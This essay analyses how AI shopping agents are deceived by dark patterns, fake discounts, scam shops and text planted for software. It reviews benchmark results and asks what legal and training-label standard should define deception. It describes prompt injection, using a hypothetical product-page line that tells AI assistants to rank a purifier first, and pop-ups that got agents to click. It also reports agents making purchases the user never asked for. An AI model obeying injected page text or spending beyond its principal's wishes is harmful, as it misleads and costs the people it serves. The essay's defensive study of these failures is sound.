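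Recognising a trick doesn't always help an agent avoid it. One website in DECEPTICON asked whether the user would "oppose not allowing" it to pass personal data to other companies. The agent identified the double negative as deceptive and worked out that the phrase means "allow", but still answered yes because it did not want to allow sharing.

### Extra items and wrong totals

The most recent detailed results on dark patterns come from Shi, Fang and Chen's *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026). They tested agents running on GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-Plus on 45 shopping tasks, from finding a product to placing the order. In one scenario, the shop added an unrequested item, such as a donation, to the basket. In another, the checkout total was 20% too high for the items in the basket. The agents' instructions included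 a one-sentence warning that the websites might not be trustworthy. All five agents still went ahead with the purchase in every run that reached the extra item or the wrong total.

The researchers then replaced the warning with explicit rules requiring the agent to check that the basket contained only what the user wanted, and that the total equalled the price of the items plus shipping and tax, minus any discounts. With these rules, the agents bought the extra item in only 11 to 27% of the runs that reached it, but they still accepted the wrong total in 75 to 100% of runs. GPT-5.1 accepted it every time, though spotting it took only simple addition. It did better when the overcharge was 50% or 100%. The rules also reduced the share of tasks with an extra item that GPT-5.1 completed, from 53% under the short warning to 9%.

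A wrong total is a false statement about the price, and a quietly added donation misrepresents what the buyer is ordering, so these results come close to measuring deception. Shi and colleagues didn't test people, but in DECEPTICON, people fell for 54.5% of the tactics that slip extra items or costs into an order, slightly more than the best agent did.

The other studies also found that warnings help only to a degree. When Cuvin and colleagues added instructions that described dark patterns and told agents to avoid them, the failure rate fell by an average of 12%. Having a second model point out suspicious elements on the page reduced it by 28.6%. Ersoy and colleagues tested increasingly detailed warnings in a few scenarios. The most detailed gave step-by-step instructions for avoiding the trick the agent was about to meet, and agents still fell for it 43% of the time. A real shopper couldn't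 give such a warning, because she doesn't know in advance which trick a website will use.

### Influence without a false claim

Agents also have habits that affect what they buy even when no one is trying to fool them. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes experiments with ACES, a system that measures what causes an agent to pick one product over another. A product's position on the page had a large effect, which varied by model. An "Overall Pick" tag made agents much more likely to choose a product, while a "Sponsored" tag made them less likely to. These choices can also change when a developer updates its model.

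None of this measures deception. Some product has to come first on the page, and putting it there makes no false claim. People are also more likely to buy what they see first. The "Overall Pick" tag would be deceptive only if the product hadn't earned it, and the "Sponsored" tag is an honest disclosure that agents seem to take into account. Position bias can still cost the principal money, because an agent that favours one part of the page may overlook a slightly cheaper or better-rated product elsewhere.

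Agents also take shortcuts when information is harder to get. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*, reports a test by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University, who put eight language models in a simulated shop and sometimes charged them an artificial cost for viewing product details. The agents were less likely to choose the lowest unit price when they faced this cost and had only a vague instruction from the user. Again, nobody had told them anything false, but a seller can benefit from the same habit by putting an important fact one click away. An agent trying to save steps probably won't open clause 14 of the purifier's terms, where the filter subscription appears.

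Advertisements designed for people often have no effect on agents. In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) built a copy of an Austrian news site and ran 300 trials with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the 120 trials where the task involved signing up for something, the agents used a strip at the bottom of the screen or a link at the top, and never clicked the picture banners at the sides. Their software read the page's code, in which the banners had no buttons. When the researchers laid a button over each banner, the agents clicked the one on the left every time.

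In a more worrying test from the same study, agents were told to look for contests and sign up, but they could enter a prize draw only by buying a subscription. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet bought it in every trial, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 70%. The instructions also included card details, which the agents could have taken as permission to pay. The agents misjudged what the user wanted, but nothing suggests that they believed anything false about the draw.

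### Fake deals and fake shops

Two tests from November 2026 come closer to ordinary fraud. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) tested nine models on Christmas shopping over 6,156 runs. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of runs, and Claude Opus was the only one that never did. If the nine models had equal numbers of runs, the other eight bought the fake deal about 42% of the time on average. Claude Opus's result shows that a model can resist this kind of deal, but a perfect score is useful to a shopper only if the model also accepts genuine bargains, because an agent that refused every discount would score just as well.

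DECEPTICON gives an example of a false discount persuading an agent. Two air fryers both cost $882.90, but the page described one of them as reduced from $1,669.99. The agent bought that one, reasoning that the sale price made it the better option "in terms of value or original quality". It treated the former price as evidence about the product, as the seller of the air purifier hopes shoppers will do with "was £240" in line (c). This is among the clearest examples in these studies of an agent forming a belief because of a seller's claim and then acting on it.

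A fake shop is harder to detect from its own pages because a scammer can copy a real shop's pages exactly. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a study in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy 151 brands. Risky websites, such as those that impersonated real retailers or sold knock-offs, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. In the answers that included a risky site, the chatbots recommended shopping there 57% of the time, listed it without comment 34% of the time and warned the shopper away 9% of the time. They did worse with smaller brands and with questions about a brand's regional websites.

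Podqi tested recommendations, and a person who receives a bad one can still check the shop before paying, but an agent with permission to buy might not. According to CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026), scammers now use AI to make convincing copies of real shops, and shopping agents often can't tell the difference. People fall for copied shops too, and without a human comparison we can't say whether agents are worse at spotting them.

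### Text written for software

Line (f) of the purifier page tells AI assistants to rank the product first. Security researchers call this prompt injection, which means planting text on a web page in the hope that an agent will obey it as if it came from the agent's own principal. *SovereignPA-Bench* describes it as well documented and cites research that found it in shopping reviews. It mostly doesn't work on people, because they don't treat text on a product page as instructions they have to follow.

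Pop-ups that demand a click work in a similar way. Shi and colleagues tried one that offered a 90% discount, one that claimed the computer needed a critical update, and one that reported an error. After the one-sentence warning, GPT-4o clicked on each in 53 to 62% of runs, and GPT-5.1 never did. Some models clicked more often when a second AI model had written the message to fit the shopper's goal. GPT-4o's rate rose from 53% to 83%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 62% to 100%, while GPT-5.1's was only 2%. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 suggests that developers can train models to ignore such pop-ups. But GPT-5.1 was the model that accepted every 20% overcharge, so resistance to one tactic is weak evidence of resistance to another.

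A false error message is deceptive in the ordinary sense. An instruction such as line (f) may not be, since it makes no claim about the purifier. If it works, it confuses the agent about whose instructions to follow, which is closer to manipulation. But a principal who receives the resulting recommendation may well falsely believe that the agent chose the purifier on its merits.

### Tactics that fool people, agents or both

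The table sorts the tactics that researchers have tested on both people and agents. The percentages show how often each group fell for a tactic, and the ranges cover the different agents in each study. The figures from Cuvin and colleagues are for their generated sites.

| Mainly fools | Tactic | People | Agents | What a failure suggests | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Fees and other facts hidden behind a link | 82% | 85–92% | Deception or inattention | Guo and colleagues |
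| Both | Options selected in advance | 56% | 63–87% | Deception or inattention | Guo and colleagues |
| Both | Confusing wording | 53% | 48–66% | Deception | Guo and colleagues |
| Both | Items or costs slipped into an order | 55% | 50–86% | Deception or inattention | Cuvin and colleagues |
| Agents | Doubtful or invented popularity | 18% | 60–94% | Deception, if the claim is false | Cuvin and colleagues |
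| Agents | Deadlines and scarcity | 23% | 50–88% | Deception, if the claim is false | Cuvin and colleagues |
| Agents | Obstacles in the way of a task | 44% | 86–100% | Influence | Cuvin and colleagues |
| Neither | Wording that makes the user feel guilty | 15% | 3–17% | Influence | Guo and colleagues |

The four tactics that fool both people and agents all work by going unnoticed. The evidence for them is fairly consistent, though the rate for hidden facts probably overstates deception. Guo and colleagues counted a failure whenever someone never clicked on a line like "See extra fee of the product", but a shopper may skip that line because she doesn't care about the fee. The purifier's pre-ticked filter subscription in line (e) is easy to miss in the same way, so an agent no more careful than a person would often buy the filters.

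It is less certain which tactics fool mainly agents, because the figures come from one study, which SusBench contradicts on popularity. A plausible reason why agents might be more vulnerable to these tactics is that an agent may read a whole sales message and remember it later, as Gemini did with Air Fryer B. The people Guo and colleagues interviewed said they hardly read pop-ups and offers and closed them by reflex. That habit makes them easy to catch with a double negative, but gives a sales message little chance to persuade them. Text addressed to software also belongs with the tactics that fool mainly agents, although these studies didn't try it on people.

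Tactics that fool mainly people are hard to find. Guilt rarely worked on either people or agents. Picture banners are the best candidate, since agents that read a page's code ignored them in one experiment, and none of the five agents in another, by Shi and colleagues, clicked on a standard banner. But neither experiment showed the banners to people, who also ignore most advertisements. In SusBench, pop-ups with a hard-to-find close button caught 14% of people, at most 7% of the agents that read the page's code, and 34% of the agents that relied on screenshots. With only 29 participants, SusBench found no statistically significant difference between people and agents on any single tactic.

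The experiments also did not isolate misleading truths such as line (b), the claim that the purifier "removes 99.97% of particles". Much of the case law concerns this kind of deception. To find out whether such a claim misleads agents, researchers could give them the same copy test they give human shoppers. Until someone does this, it is unclear whether agents draw the same false inference as people.

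## Is a "reasonable agent" standard coherent?

A copy test on agents would show what they conclude from a page, but not whether their conclusions should decide if the page is deceptive. Lawmakers wrote the existing tests for human readers. In *Custobots and consumer law*, Malloch and Rust (2026) ask whether those tests would still be appropriate if customers and merchants both used software to deal with each other. One answer is to judge a page by its likely effect on a reasonable AI agent, as US law now judges it by its effect on a reasonable consumer. European law, which uses an average consumer, would then also need an average "custobot", or robot customer.

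Saying what a reasonable agent would believe requires a definition of "believe" that fits software. Here, an agent believes a claim if it passes the claim on to its principal as fact or chooses differently because of it. Researchers can test for the first by questioning the agent after it has read the page, and for the second by changing the claim and running the purchase again. By this definition, the agent in DECEPTICON that chose an air fryer because of its supposed former price believed that price was real.

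A claim that would mislead "a reasonable agent" could be any of the following:

- a claim that misleads typical agents, meaning the ones people actually use
- a claim that would mislead even a well-designed agent
- a claim that would mislead the human principal, acting reasonably, if someone showed her the same material

These definitions give different verdicts on the air purifier listing, and the word "reasonable" doesn't help to choose between them.

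### What people mean by "reasonable"

Legal theorists have long disagreed about whether reasonable conduct is what most people do or what people should do. In experiments published in 2018, the legal scholar Kevin Tobia found that ordinary people mix the two. When he asked about the delay before a criminal trial, people put the average at 17 weeks, the ideal at 7 and a reasonable delay at 10. The loan interest rates and lawyers' fees they considered reasonable also fell between the average and the ideal.

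The reasonable consumer in US law is a similar mixture. She skips small print, as real shoppers do, but she isn't fooled by everything that has fooled a real shopper. Judges and jurors can imagine her fairly easily because they have spent their lives among shoppers.

People have much less to go on when the agent is software. Few know how a typical shopping agent reads a page, and experts don't agree on how it should. If a developer asked annotators what a reasonable agent would believe, one might picture an agent that checks every claim and another a chatbot that trusts everything, and the developer couldn't tell this from their labels. Tobia asked about amounts and delays, so this is an extrapolation from his results, but it is a good reason for developers to tell annotators what kind of agent to assume.

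### What typical agents believe

A standard based on the typical agent is attractive because researchers can measure how that agent responds. Showing a page to a thousand copies of an agent is much easier than recruiting a thousand shoppers, and it requires no theory of how agents ought to think.

However, there may be no stable average to measure. Agents built on the same model can differ greatly in how often dark patterns fool them, because the software around the model differs. Instructions matter too. For example, explicit rules for checking the basket made agents much less likely to buy unrequested items. A user who tells her agent to be careful with her money may therefore have a much less trusting agent than someone who tells the same product to hurry up. An average across agents would partly reflect the instructions that users happened to write.

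When an advertisement misleads 15% of people, those people are scattered through the population, but copies of one agent with similar instructions will also often misread a page in the same way. Suppose a page misleads one company's agent every time and no other agent, and that company handles 20% of purchases. The page has misled a fifth of the market, more than the share in the Firestone case. If customers then leave that company and its share drops to 5%, the page falls below every figure that Preston and Richards accept as sound, so it no longer counts as deceptive even though the seller hasn't changed it.

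Training makes the standard circular. For example, an invented former price might mislead 60% of agents. If developers label such prices as deceptive and train on the labels, the next generation of agents might be misled by only 3% of them. The standard would then no longer count these prices as deceptive, because they don't mislead typical agents. A developer who updated the labels accordingly would remove these examples of deception from the training data, and a later model might be misled again.

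An agent that applied the standard to its own reading would do even worse. Suppose most other agents are copies of it. If it sees through a claim, it will conclude that typical agents aren't fooled and that the claim isn't deceptive. If it doesn't, it has no reason to flag the claim, so it flags nothing in either case.

Human standards are circular too, since shoppers learn from being cheated, and the law has still worked. But shoppers learn over decades, and the judge who applies the test doesn't also retrain them. A developer could avoid the circularity by comparing new agents with a fixed set of older ones. This would work as a measurement, but somebody would have to choose which agents to keep, and that choice would decide how gullible an agent may reasonably be. The standard would then no longer depend on what is typical.

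Measurements of typical agents are still useful as evidence of harm. A regulator deciding which sellers to pursue first would want to know which pages mislead the agents people use today.

### What a well-designed agent should believe

A developer could instead describe a competent agent and ask whether it would believe the claim. The description might require the agent to read each page through to the payment screen, add up the total, and treat text on the page as information from the seller, never as an order from its principal. The description stays the same when agents improve, so the standard isn't circular.

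The difficulty is that expecting more of the agent means expecting less of the seller. A well-designed agent would look up the purifier's price history before believing "was £240". If it found the right records, it wouldn't be misled, so line (c) wouldn't count as deceptive. If the standard were an agent that never believed anything false, no seller would count as deceptive. This returns to *caveat emptor*, except that the buyer's software is now responsible for inspecting the goods.

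The standard for how an agent should behave should be separate from the standard for judging what it reads. People expect a bank to buy a good safe, but a burglar is still guilty if the safe was a poor one. Similarly, a developer can train an agent to check every advertised former price and still teach it to call an invented one deceptive.

A more moderate version would assume that the agent reads whatever the seller shows it but has no other information. One argument for dividing the work this way is that reading takes an agent little effort, whereas the seller may be the only one who knows what it charged last spring. The invented price would be deceptive under this version, but small print is harder to deal with.

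### When the reader can read everything

Suppose the pre-ticked filter subscription in line (e) has the vague label "Keep my air fresh", and clause 14 of the terms sets the price at £8 a month. After a year the purifier will have cost £216, over the shopper's limit of £150.

This disclosure would mislead human buyers, who almost never open the terms, but an agent can read all of them in seconds. If it does, it will know about the £8 and can untick the box or choose another machine. The seller could then argue that it told the truth to a customer who was able to read the terms.

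But agents that can read the terms don't always do so. When Guo and colleagues hid fees and other facts behind a link, agents missed them at least as often as people did. If the law excused sellers because agents could in principle find hidden terms, it would remove a protection that most shoppers with agents still need.

The seller might also appeal to the law on human agents. English and American courts generally treat a principal as knowing what her agent learned while acting for her, so a shopper who sent a human buyer to read clause 14 would have little basis for complaining that nobody told her. But that rule is paired with the human agent's duty to pass on what he learns, and the principal can sue him if he doesn't. A shopper whose software doesn't report the £8 may have no comparable claim against anyone. It would be unfair to let sellers rely on the rule before shoppers have similar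 protection.

Because agents read quickly, lawmakers could require fewer disclosures, expecting an agent to find what it needs, or require more detailed ones in a form that software can read. The EU is partly taking the second approach with its digital product passports, which will hold data on materials and repair. More disclosure seems better, because with less of it a buyer's protection would depend on how good an agent she could afford.

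A shopping agent that reads clause 14 should still flag it, because the clause would deceive the person paying even though it hasn't deceived the agent. A seller that puts an important cost where few people will look may also have hidden other things.

### When the agent and its principal believe different things

An agent can be wrong about a product when its principal is not. It may report that the purifier is half price when the shopper has bought two before and knows they always cost about £120. The reverse can also happen. If the agent reads clause 14, leaves the box ticked and sends her the message "Bought: air purifier, £120", she is left with a false belief even though the agent had the facts.

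In that second case, the seller hid the charge and the agent then failed to mention it. A standard for judging sellers can address only what the seller did. The agent's own duties to her determine whether it should have spoken up.

The shopper could catch some of the agent's errors by looking at the page before she pays, but she may not look. SCL's *When AI Acts*, a legal commentary on the UK's response to AI agents, notes official concern that people will defer too readily to automated decisions and become less able to scrutinise the results. A shopper who checks nothing believes whatever her agent passes on, so a claim that misleads the agent usually misleads her too.

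One option is therefore to ignore the agent's beliefs and ask what the principal would reasonably have believed if she had seen the same material. This keeps the existing law, including its cases and copy tests, and protects the person whose money is at stake. The standard is also stable, because a new model doesn't change how people read.

The test needs to specify how the imaginary principal would see the material. An agent may compare forty listings and read the code behind each page. If she had time to study all of that, she would be no different from the tireless well-designed agent, and clause 14 would count as adequate disclosure. She should get only the time and attention that shoppers normally give to this kind of purchase.

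### A line that no human would believe

Line (f), which tells AI assistants to rank the purifier first, is the hardest case for the principal test. A person who saw it wouldn't form a false belief about the purifier and might rightly start to distrust the seller. A well-designed agent wouldn't obey the line, and many typical agents may soon ignore it too. The most blatant trick on the page could therefore count as non-deceptive under all three versions of the reasonable agent standard.

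The FTC's rule on targeted groups might cover line (f), because the seller aimed it at a particular audience. If that audience is AI assistants, we have to ask how the line would affect a reasonable assistant, which brings back all the earlier difficulties. The rule is also about groups of consumers, and software isn't a consumer. It works better to treat the targeted group as shoppers who use AI assistants. If the trick works, a shopper who receives the recommendation reasonably assumes that her agent chose the purifier on its merits. That belief is false and likely to affect what she buys, and the seller caused it.

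This approach doesn't require courts to decide what software believes. It also covers tricks that fail, because the FTC asks only whether a practice is likely to mislead. The test must cover what the shopper believes when her agent reports back, as well as what she would have believed from reading the page. No court appears to have applied the rule this way, so a seller could reasonably dispute it.

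It would also be wrong to condemn everything a seller writes for software to read. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, discusses "advertising" to AI agents together with prompt injection, and observes that some sellers may only be encouraging an agent to buy from them, while others may try to induce unauthorised purchases or extract a user's confidential data. A table of specifications that an agent can read easily is advertising too, and it helps the buyer if the figures are true.

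### Can anyone deceive a machine in law?

English criminal law once had offences of obtaining things by deception, which were usually thought to require a human mind to deceive. Someone who cheated a machine might have committed theft or another offence, but not deception. The Fraud Act 2006 replaced those offences with a crime that doesn't require anyone to be fooled. Under section 2, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to make a gain or cause a loss. Section 2(5) adds that a representation may count as made if someone submits it to a system or device designed to receive or respond to communications, "with or without human intervention".

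Parliament thus avoided the question of what machines believe by making the offence depend only on what the speaker says and why. The invented £240 is a false statement of fact, so a seller who dishonestly gave it to a shopping agent for profit might commit the offence. It is unclear whether a seller "submits" a statement to an agent by putting it on a web page for the agent to collect. Line (f) probably falls outside the section because an instruction isn't a representation unless it implies some fact.

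Prosecutors in the United States have had trouble with two cases in which the immediate target was software. In 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million in cryptocurrency from Mango Markets, a platform that made loans automatically. He traded with himself to push up the price of a token and then borrowed against his inflated holdings. A jury convicted him in 2024, but in May 2025 the trial judge set aside two of the convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district. The judge acquitted him of the third charge, wire fraud, because the evidence didn't show that he had told the platform anything false.

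In the other case, prosecutors accused the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno of taking about $25 million in 2023 from traders who used bots on the Ethereum network. The brothers allegedly offered transactions as bait, knowing that the bots would chase them, and then used a false digital signature to gain access to the pending trades and alter them. The defence argued that the brothers had outplayed predatory bots in a market that had no rule against what they did. The jury couldn't agree, the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025, and prosecutors asked for a new trial.

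Neither outcome establishes that a machine can't be deceived. Eisenberg's acquittal depended on whether he had made a false statement, and the hung jury in the other case sets no precedent. Both cases also came from markets where participants disagreed about the rules. A shop that sells air purifiers to the public makes ordinary statements of fact under well-established consumer law, so lines (b) to (e) raise fewer of these problems. The cases are more relevant to tricks like line (f), where a seller exploits how the software works and can deny having said anything untrue.

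### Extending the human test or writing a new one

The simplest legal response is to keep the human test and apply it to purchases by agents. According to Malloch and Rust, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, starts from this position and thinks the law applies whether a person makes a decision directly or delegates it to a bot. Sellers wouldn't need to learn a new standard, and a shopper wouldn't lose protection by using an agent. The weakness is that this test handles tricks aimed only at software through an indirect argument about what the shopper later believes.

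A separate rule could deal with those tricks directly. The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts model laws, has proposed one for "digital assistants" that would forbid businesses from designing or running their online interfaces in a way likely to materially distort or impair an assistant's ability to perform its functions. The wording follows the ban on manipulative interfaces in the EU's Digital Services Act, but drops the reference to free and informed decisions, which would be odd to apply to software. Line (f) would clearly break such a rule, even without proof of a false belief.

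This is less precise. An honest shop with badly written code also impairs an agent, and a concert hall may have good reasons to block agents that buy up tickets. It is also unclear what an assistant's "functions" are. If the provider built the assistant to favour the provider's business partners, favouring them is arguably one of its functions. And because the rule concerns interference of every kind, a developer can't use it to decide whether the claim "removes 99.97% of particles" is deceptive. The rule would work better as an addition to the human test than as a replacement.

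### Making the agent's provider responsible

Other proposals focus on the company that supplies the agent. Van Loo, in *Consumer Agents*, argues that US consumer law has focused on the relationship between buyer and seller since the 1930s. In that decade, Congress strengthened outside help for workers, through unions, and for investors, through stockbrokers, but did nothing similar for consumers. He thinks the FTC could in theory ban any single manipulative practice, but that there are too many to ban one at a time. An agent that compares every shop's final prices, including fees, would make many of these practices pointless.

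Van Loo argues that the law should first remove the legal and technical barriers that established companies use against consumers' helpers, such as Amazon's blocking of outside shopping agents. It should then make sure that the helpers are loyal, in some cases by imposing a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to put the client's interests first. He supports this higher standard because people may trust a helper too much or be unable to judge how well it performs.

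In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher also start from the idea that the old framework assumes a person deliberates somewhere in the transaction. They worry most that a dominant retailer will supply an agent that favours the retailer's own goods, and that this bias will be harder to detect than a salesperson's. They propose "algorithmic nutrition labels" that would state which sources an agent consults, whether it favours affiliated sellers and how it weights its recommendations. Independent auditors would verify the labels. Users could also take their data to a competing agent, and could switch off automatic buying when, for example, they are choosing a gift. Because the technology changes quickly, the rules would expire unless lawmakers renewed them.

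In June 2026 Senator Warner's office (2026) circulated a summary of a draft AI AGENT Act, which takes up the idea of loyalty. It would require an agent with access to a user's email, shopping accounts and credit cards to act in a "fiduciary-like manner". Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't specify how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share the losses when an agent acts without authorisation.

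There is a strong argument for putting duties on providers. A shopper can't retrain her agent, but its provider can correct a mistake for every user at once, and a duty of loyalty to users would give it more reason to do so. The evidence also suggests that Van Loo's remedy needs such pressure, because agents won't make hidden fees pointless if they accept wrong totals at the checkout, as those tested by Shi and colleagues usually did.

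But a duty of loyalty doesn't define deception. A provider that promised to protect its users from deceptive sellers would still need a standard for deciding whether line (b) was deceptive. The audited labels that Bartholomew and Becher propose also lack such a standard, although they could be extended to report how often an agent believes false claims and how often it rejects honest ones. Making providers responsible could also give sellers an excuse. If the purifier's maker could blame a careless agent for believing the £240 figure, it would have less reason to stop printing that figure. Provider duties should therefore come on top of the seller's duty not to deceive.

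### What UK regulators have said

UK regulators have published more on consumer agents in 2026 than ever before, though mostly about the companies that supply or use them. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the CMA published a research paper and business guidance on 9 March, and that both treat an AI agent's conduct the same way as a human's.

Under the CMA's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. Breaches of consumer law can lead to fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. A business should train its agents not to mislead customers by what they say or leave out. In all the worked examples, a business uses an agent to deal with its own customers, for instance to run a marketing campaign or process refunds. The closest example to a shopping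 agent is a deal-comparison service, which should disclose how much of the market it has searched and any links with suppliers. The guidance doesn't discuss a seller who gives that service false information.

Later that month, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the CMA and the regulators for financial services, data protection and communications, published a more relevant paper. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) records a concern among the people the DRCF consulted that retail websites may be designed to appeal to an agent's goals and highlight particular offers. Consumers may be unaware of this influence or unable to contest it. The paper suggests keeping a human involved in decisions or preventing agents from carrying out certain functions. It discusses prompt injection separately, as a form of cyberattack. It states that it shouldn't be taken as an indication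 of current or future policy, so it doesn't bind sellers.

The regulators became more specific in the autumn, as companies prepared to launch personal agents in the UK. On 30 October the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) set out how existing law applies to such agents and how the four regulators would work together. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a joint letter to ministers on what it expects of companies bringing agents to market. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the regulators' complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

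Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November. In a statement that day, the CMA (2026) said that suppliers must explain an agent's risks and limitations, give people easy control over it, and keep their terms consistent with their marketing. Meta had already made its terms fairer after discussions with the CMA. At about the same time, the financial regulator, the FCA, published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses companies that develop or deploy agents in financial services.

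The CMA's statement on Muse may indirectly affect sellers who try to mislead an agent, though it doesn't mention them. If an agent regularly treats invented discounts as real, its users would want to know about that limitation, and the supplier arguably has to tell them. A supplier that would be embarrassed to publish such a warning has a reason to fix the problem.

Sellers are also still subject to ordinary law. The CMA's March guidance lists genuine price reductions among the things to consider under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, so the purifier's seller would have trouble defending the invented £240 whether a person or an agent read it. The guidance has no comparable example for line (f).

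## How can a standard be turned into training labels and a threshold?

Before training an agent on a standard like "likely to mislead a reasonable consumer", a developer has to turn it into examples, usually thousands of claims from listings, each with a label that gives the right answer. The model estimates the probability that each claim is deceptive, and the training software adjusts the model when the estimate doesn't match the label. The developer then sets a threshold, which is how high the probability must be before the agent acts. Together, the labels and the threshold determine most of what the standard means in practice.

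### Four things a label could record

The simplest label records whether a statement is literally false. Annotators could instead mark whether a page uses a practice from a fixed list, such as Annex I of the EU's 2005 directive, which names practices that are unfair in all circumstances. They could also record what the principal would believe after seeing the page (the net impression) and whether that belief is false. Or they could record whether she would choose differently if she knew everything the agent knows.

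| Standard | What annotators label | What it misses | What it wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal falsity | Whether each factual statement is true | True statements that mislead, such as line (b) on particles | Bluffs in haggling, and errors that nobody cares about |
| Banned practices | Whether the page uses a practice on the list | Any trick that isn't on the list, such as line (b) or the instruction in line (f) | Honest features that look like a listed practice, such as a delivery timer |
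| Net impression | What the principal would believe, and whether it is false | Pressure and obstruction that cause no false belief | Honest claims, if annotators imagine a far-fetched implication |
| Changed choice | Whether the principal would choose differently if told all the agent knows | Falsehoods that don't affect her choice, or that the agent hasn't discovered | Honest sellers who didn't mention a better offer elsewhere |

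Lists are quick to apply, but they favour practices that are easy to define. For example, Guo and colleagues excluded nagging from the nine types of dark pattern in SusBench because it has no definable structure on the page.

The changed-choice standard resembles the FTC's account of materiality. The FTC treats consumers as injured if they "would have chosen differently but for the deception". That test requires deception as well as a changed choice. The shopper would choose differently if the agent told her that another shop sells the same purifier for £112, but the first seller hasn't deceived her by not mentioning it. So changed choice can't define deception on its own. It works better as a measure of how much a false belief matters, and an agent can apply it to one person's preferences. This has a precedent, since the FTC cites a legal restatement under which a fact can be material because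 the speaker knows that this particular listener cares about it.

Some evidence suggests that the net impression matches what people mean by deception better than literal falsity does. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had language models hold conversations in which, for example, a seller tried to persuade a buyer to view a house. Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of these conversations were. A measure of the listener's false beliefs had a correlation of 0.79 with the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was 0.61 for the share of the speaker's statements that were false and 0.58 for a model's direct ratings of each statement's deceptiveness. With only 60 conversations, some of these differences could be due to chance.

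Their measure of false beliefs starts with a list of facts about the house. A model playing the listener rates how strongly it believes each fact, before and after the conversation. The researchers add up how far these beliefs are from the truth at each point, subtract the earlier total from the later one, and divide by the number of statements the speaker made.

A developer should label each belief separately, because a true claim can cancel out a false one in the total. Suppose a shopper thinks there is a 30% chance that the purifier removes nearly all the particles from a bedroom, and the page raises this to 80%. The claim is false, so her error grows by 0.5. If the page also truthfully says that the machine is quiet, and raises her confidence in that from 40% to 90%, her error on that belief shrinks by 0.5. The total is then zero, even though the page misled her about the particles.

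The training examples also need honest claims that look like deceptive ones. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) offers a useful method, although it tests whether customer-service agents lie, not whether they detect lies. Its 112 cases each apply a written rule from a legal source or a retailer's policy. In 64 cases the customer is owed something, such as a refund, and in the other 48 the company is right to refuse. The researchers made both kinds by varying the facts that decide eligibility. A developer could similarly pair the purifier's restarting timer with a genuine delivery timer, and the invented £240 with a former price that the seller did charge. The model then couldn't succeed just by flagging every timer and discount.

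### Who supplies the labels

Surveying consumers is the most direct way to get the net-impression label, because a copy test measures what they believe. But the copy test in line (b) needed 400 shoppers to label one claim on one page. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) cites an estimate that a survey costs the US government $65,000. When the FTC reviewed its rules on "made in the USA" claims in 2020, it relied on a survey that was about 25 years old. A developer could afford surveys for some important claims, but not for a whole training set.

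Regulators' past rulings are a cheaper source of labels and come with reasons. But they are a skewed sample, because regulators bring cases against advertisements they already suspect and nobody publishes opinions on ordinary honest ones. A model trained only on rulings would learn to label most advertisements deceptive.

Officials also disagree with one another. Of the 43 challenged items in the POM Wonderful case, the judge found 19 misleading and the commissioners found 36. If the 36 include all 19, the judge and the commissioners agreed about 26 items, or 60%. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Under the same assumption, kappa for these decisions is about 0.27.

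The two experts who labelled 600 AI-written answers for Cai and colleagues agreed much more closely, with a kappa of 0.84. The scenarios made their task easier by setting out the true facts, so the experts could see what each answer had omitted or distorted. The judge and the commissioners, by contrast, had to decide what an audience would infer from an advertisement. Developers can therefore expect more consistent labels if they give annotators the facts about the product, but annotators will still disagree about what shoppers would infer.

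Arbel proposes using language models to stand in for ordinary people. Each new session with a model counts as one experimental subject. The model receives a persona, such as a 61-year-old homeowner with a high-school education, and reads one version of a scenario. The sessions share no memory, so the model can't compare versions and infer what the researcher hopes to find. Arbel suggests testing a juice labelled "made from natural fruit" by showing some personas only the front label and others the full ingredient list, which would be a copy test with simulated shoppers. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren make a related argument, that the majority patterns models learn from human culture can help courts interpret open-ended terms such as "reasonable care".

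To check the method, Arbel repeated three published studies of human judgment. In one, a customer buys something mainly to earn reward points, and the clerk lies either about what the product is or about whether it earns points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet they also thought the customer had consented more fully in that case. Seven of eight models showed the same pattern in their ratings of consent, and seven of eight showed it in their ratings of importance. But the difference in consent ratings was smaller for the models. On a seven-point scale, people's average rating was 3.68 for the lie about the product and 4.72 for the lie about points, while the models' averages were 2.08 and 2.42.

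Another study concerned a $2.99 fee that appeared only in the fine print, after the company had promised no fees. Ordinary people thought a court would probably enforce the fee, were less sure that the customer had consented to it, and were least convinced that it was fair. All eight models ranked their answers in the same order, but they judged the fee less fair than people did. Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what tends to matter to people than at estimating how much it matters.

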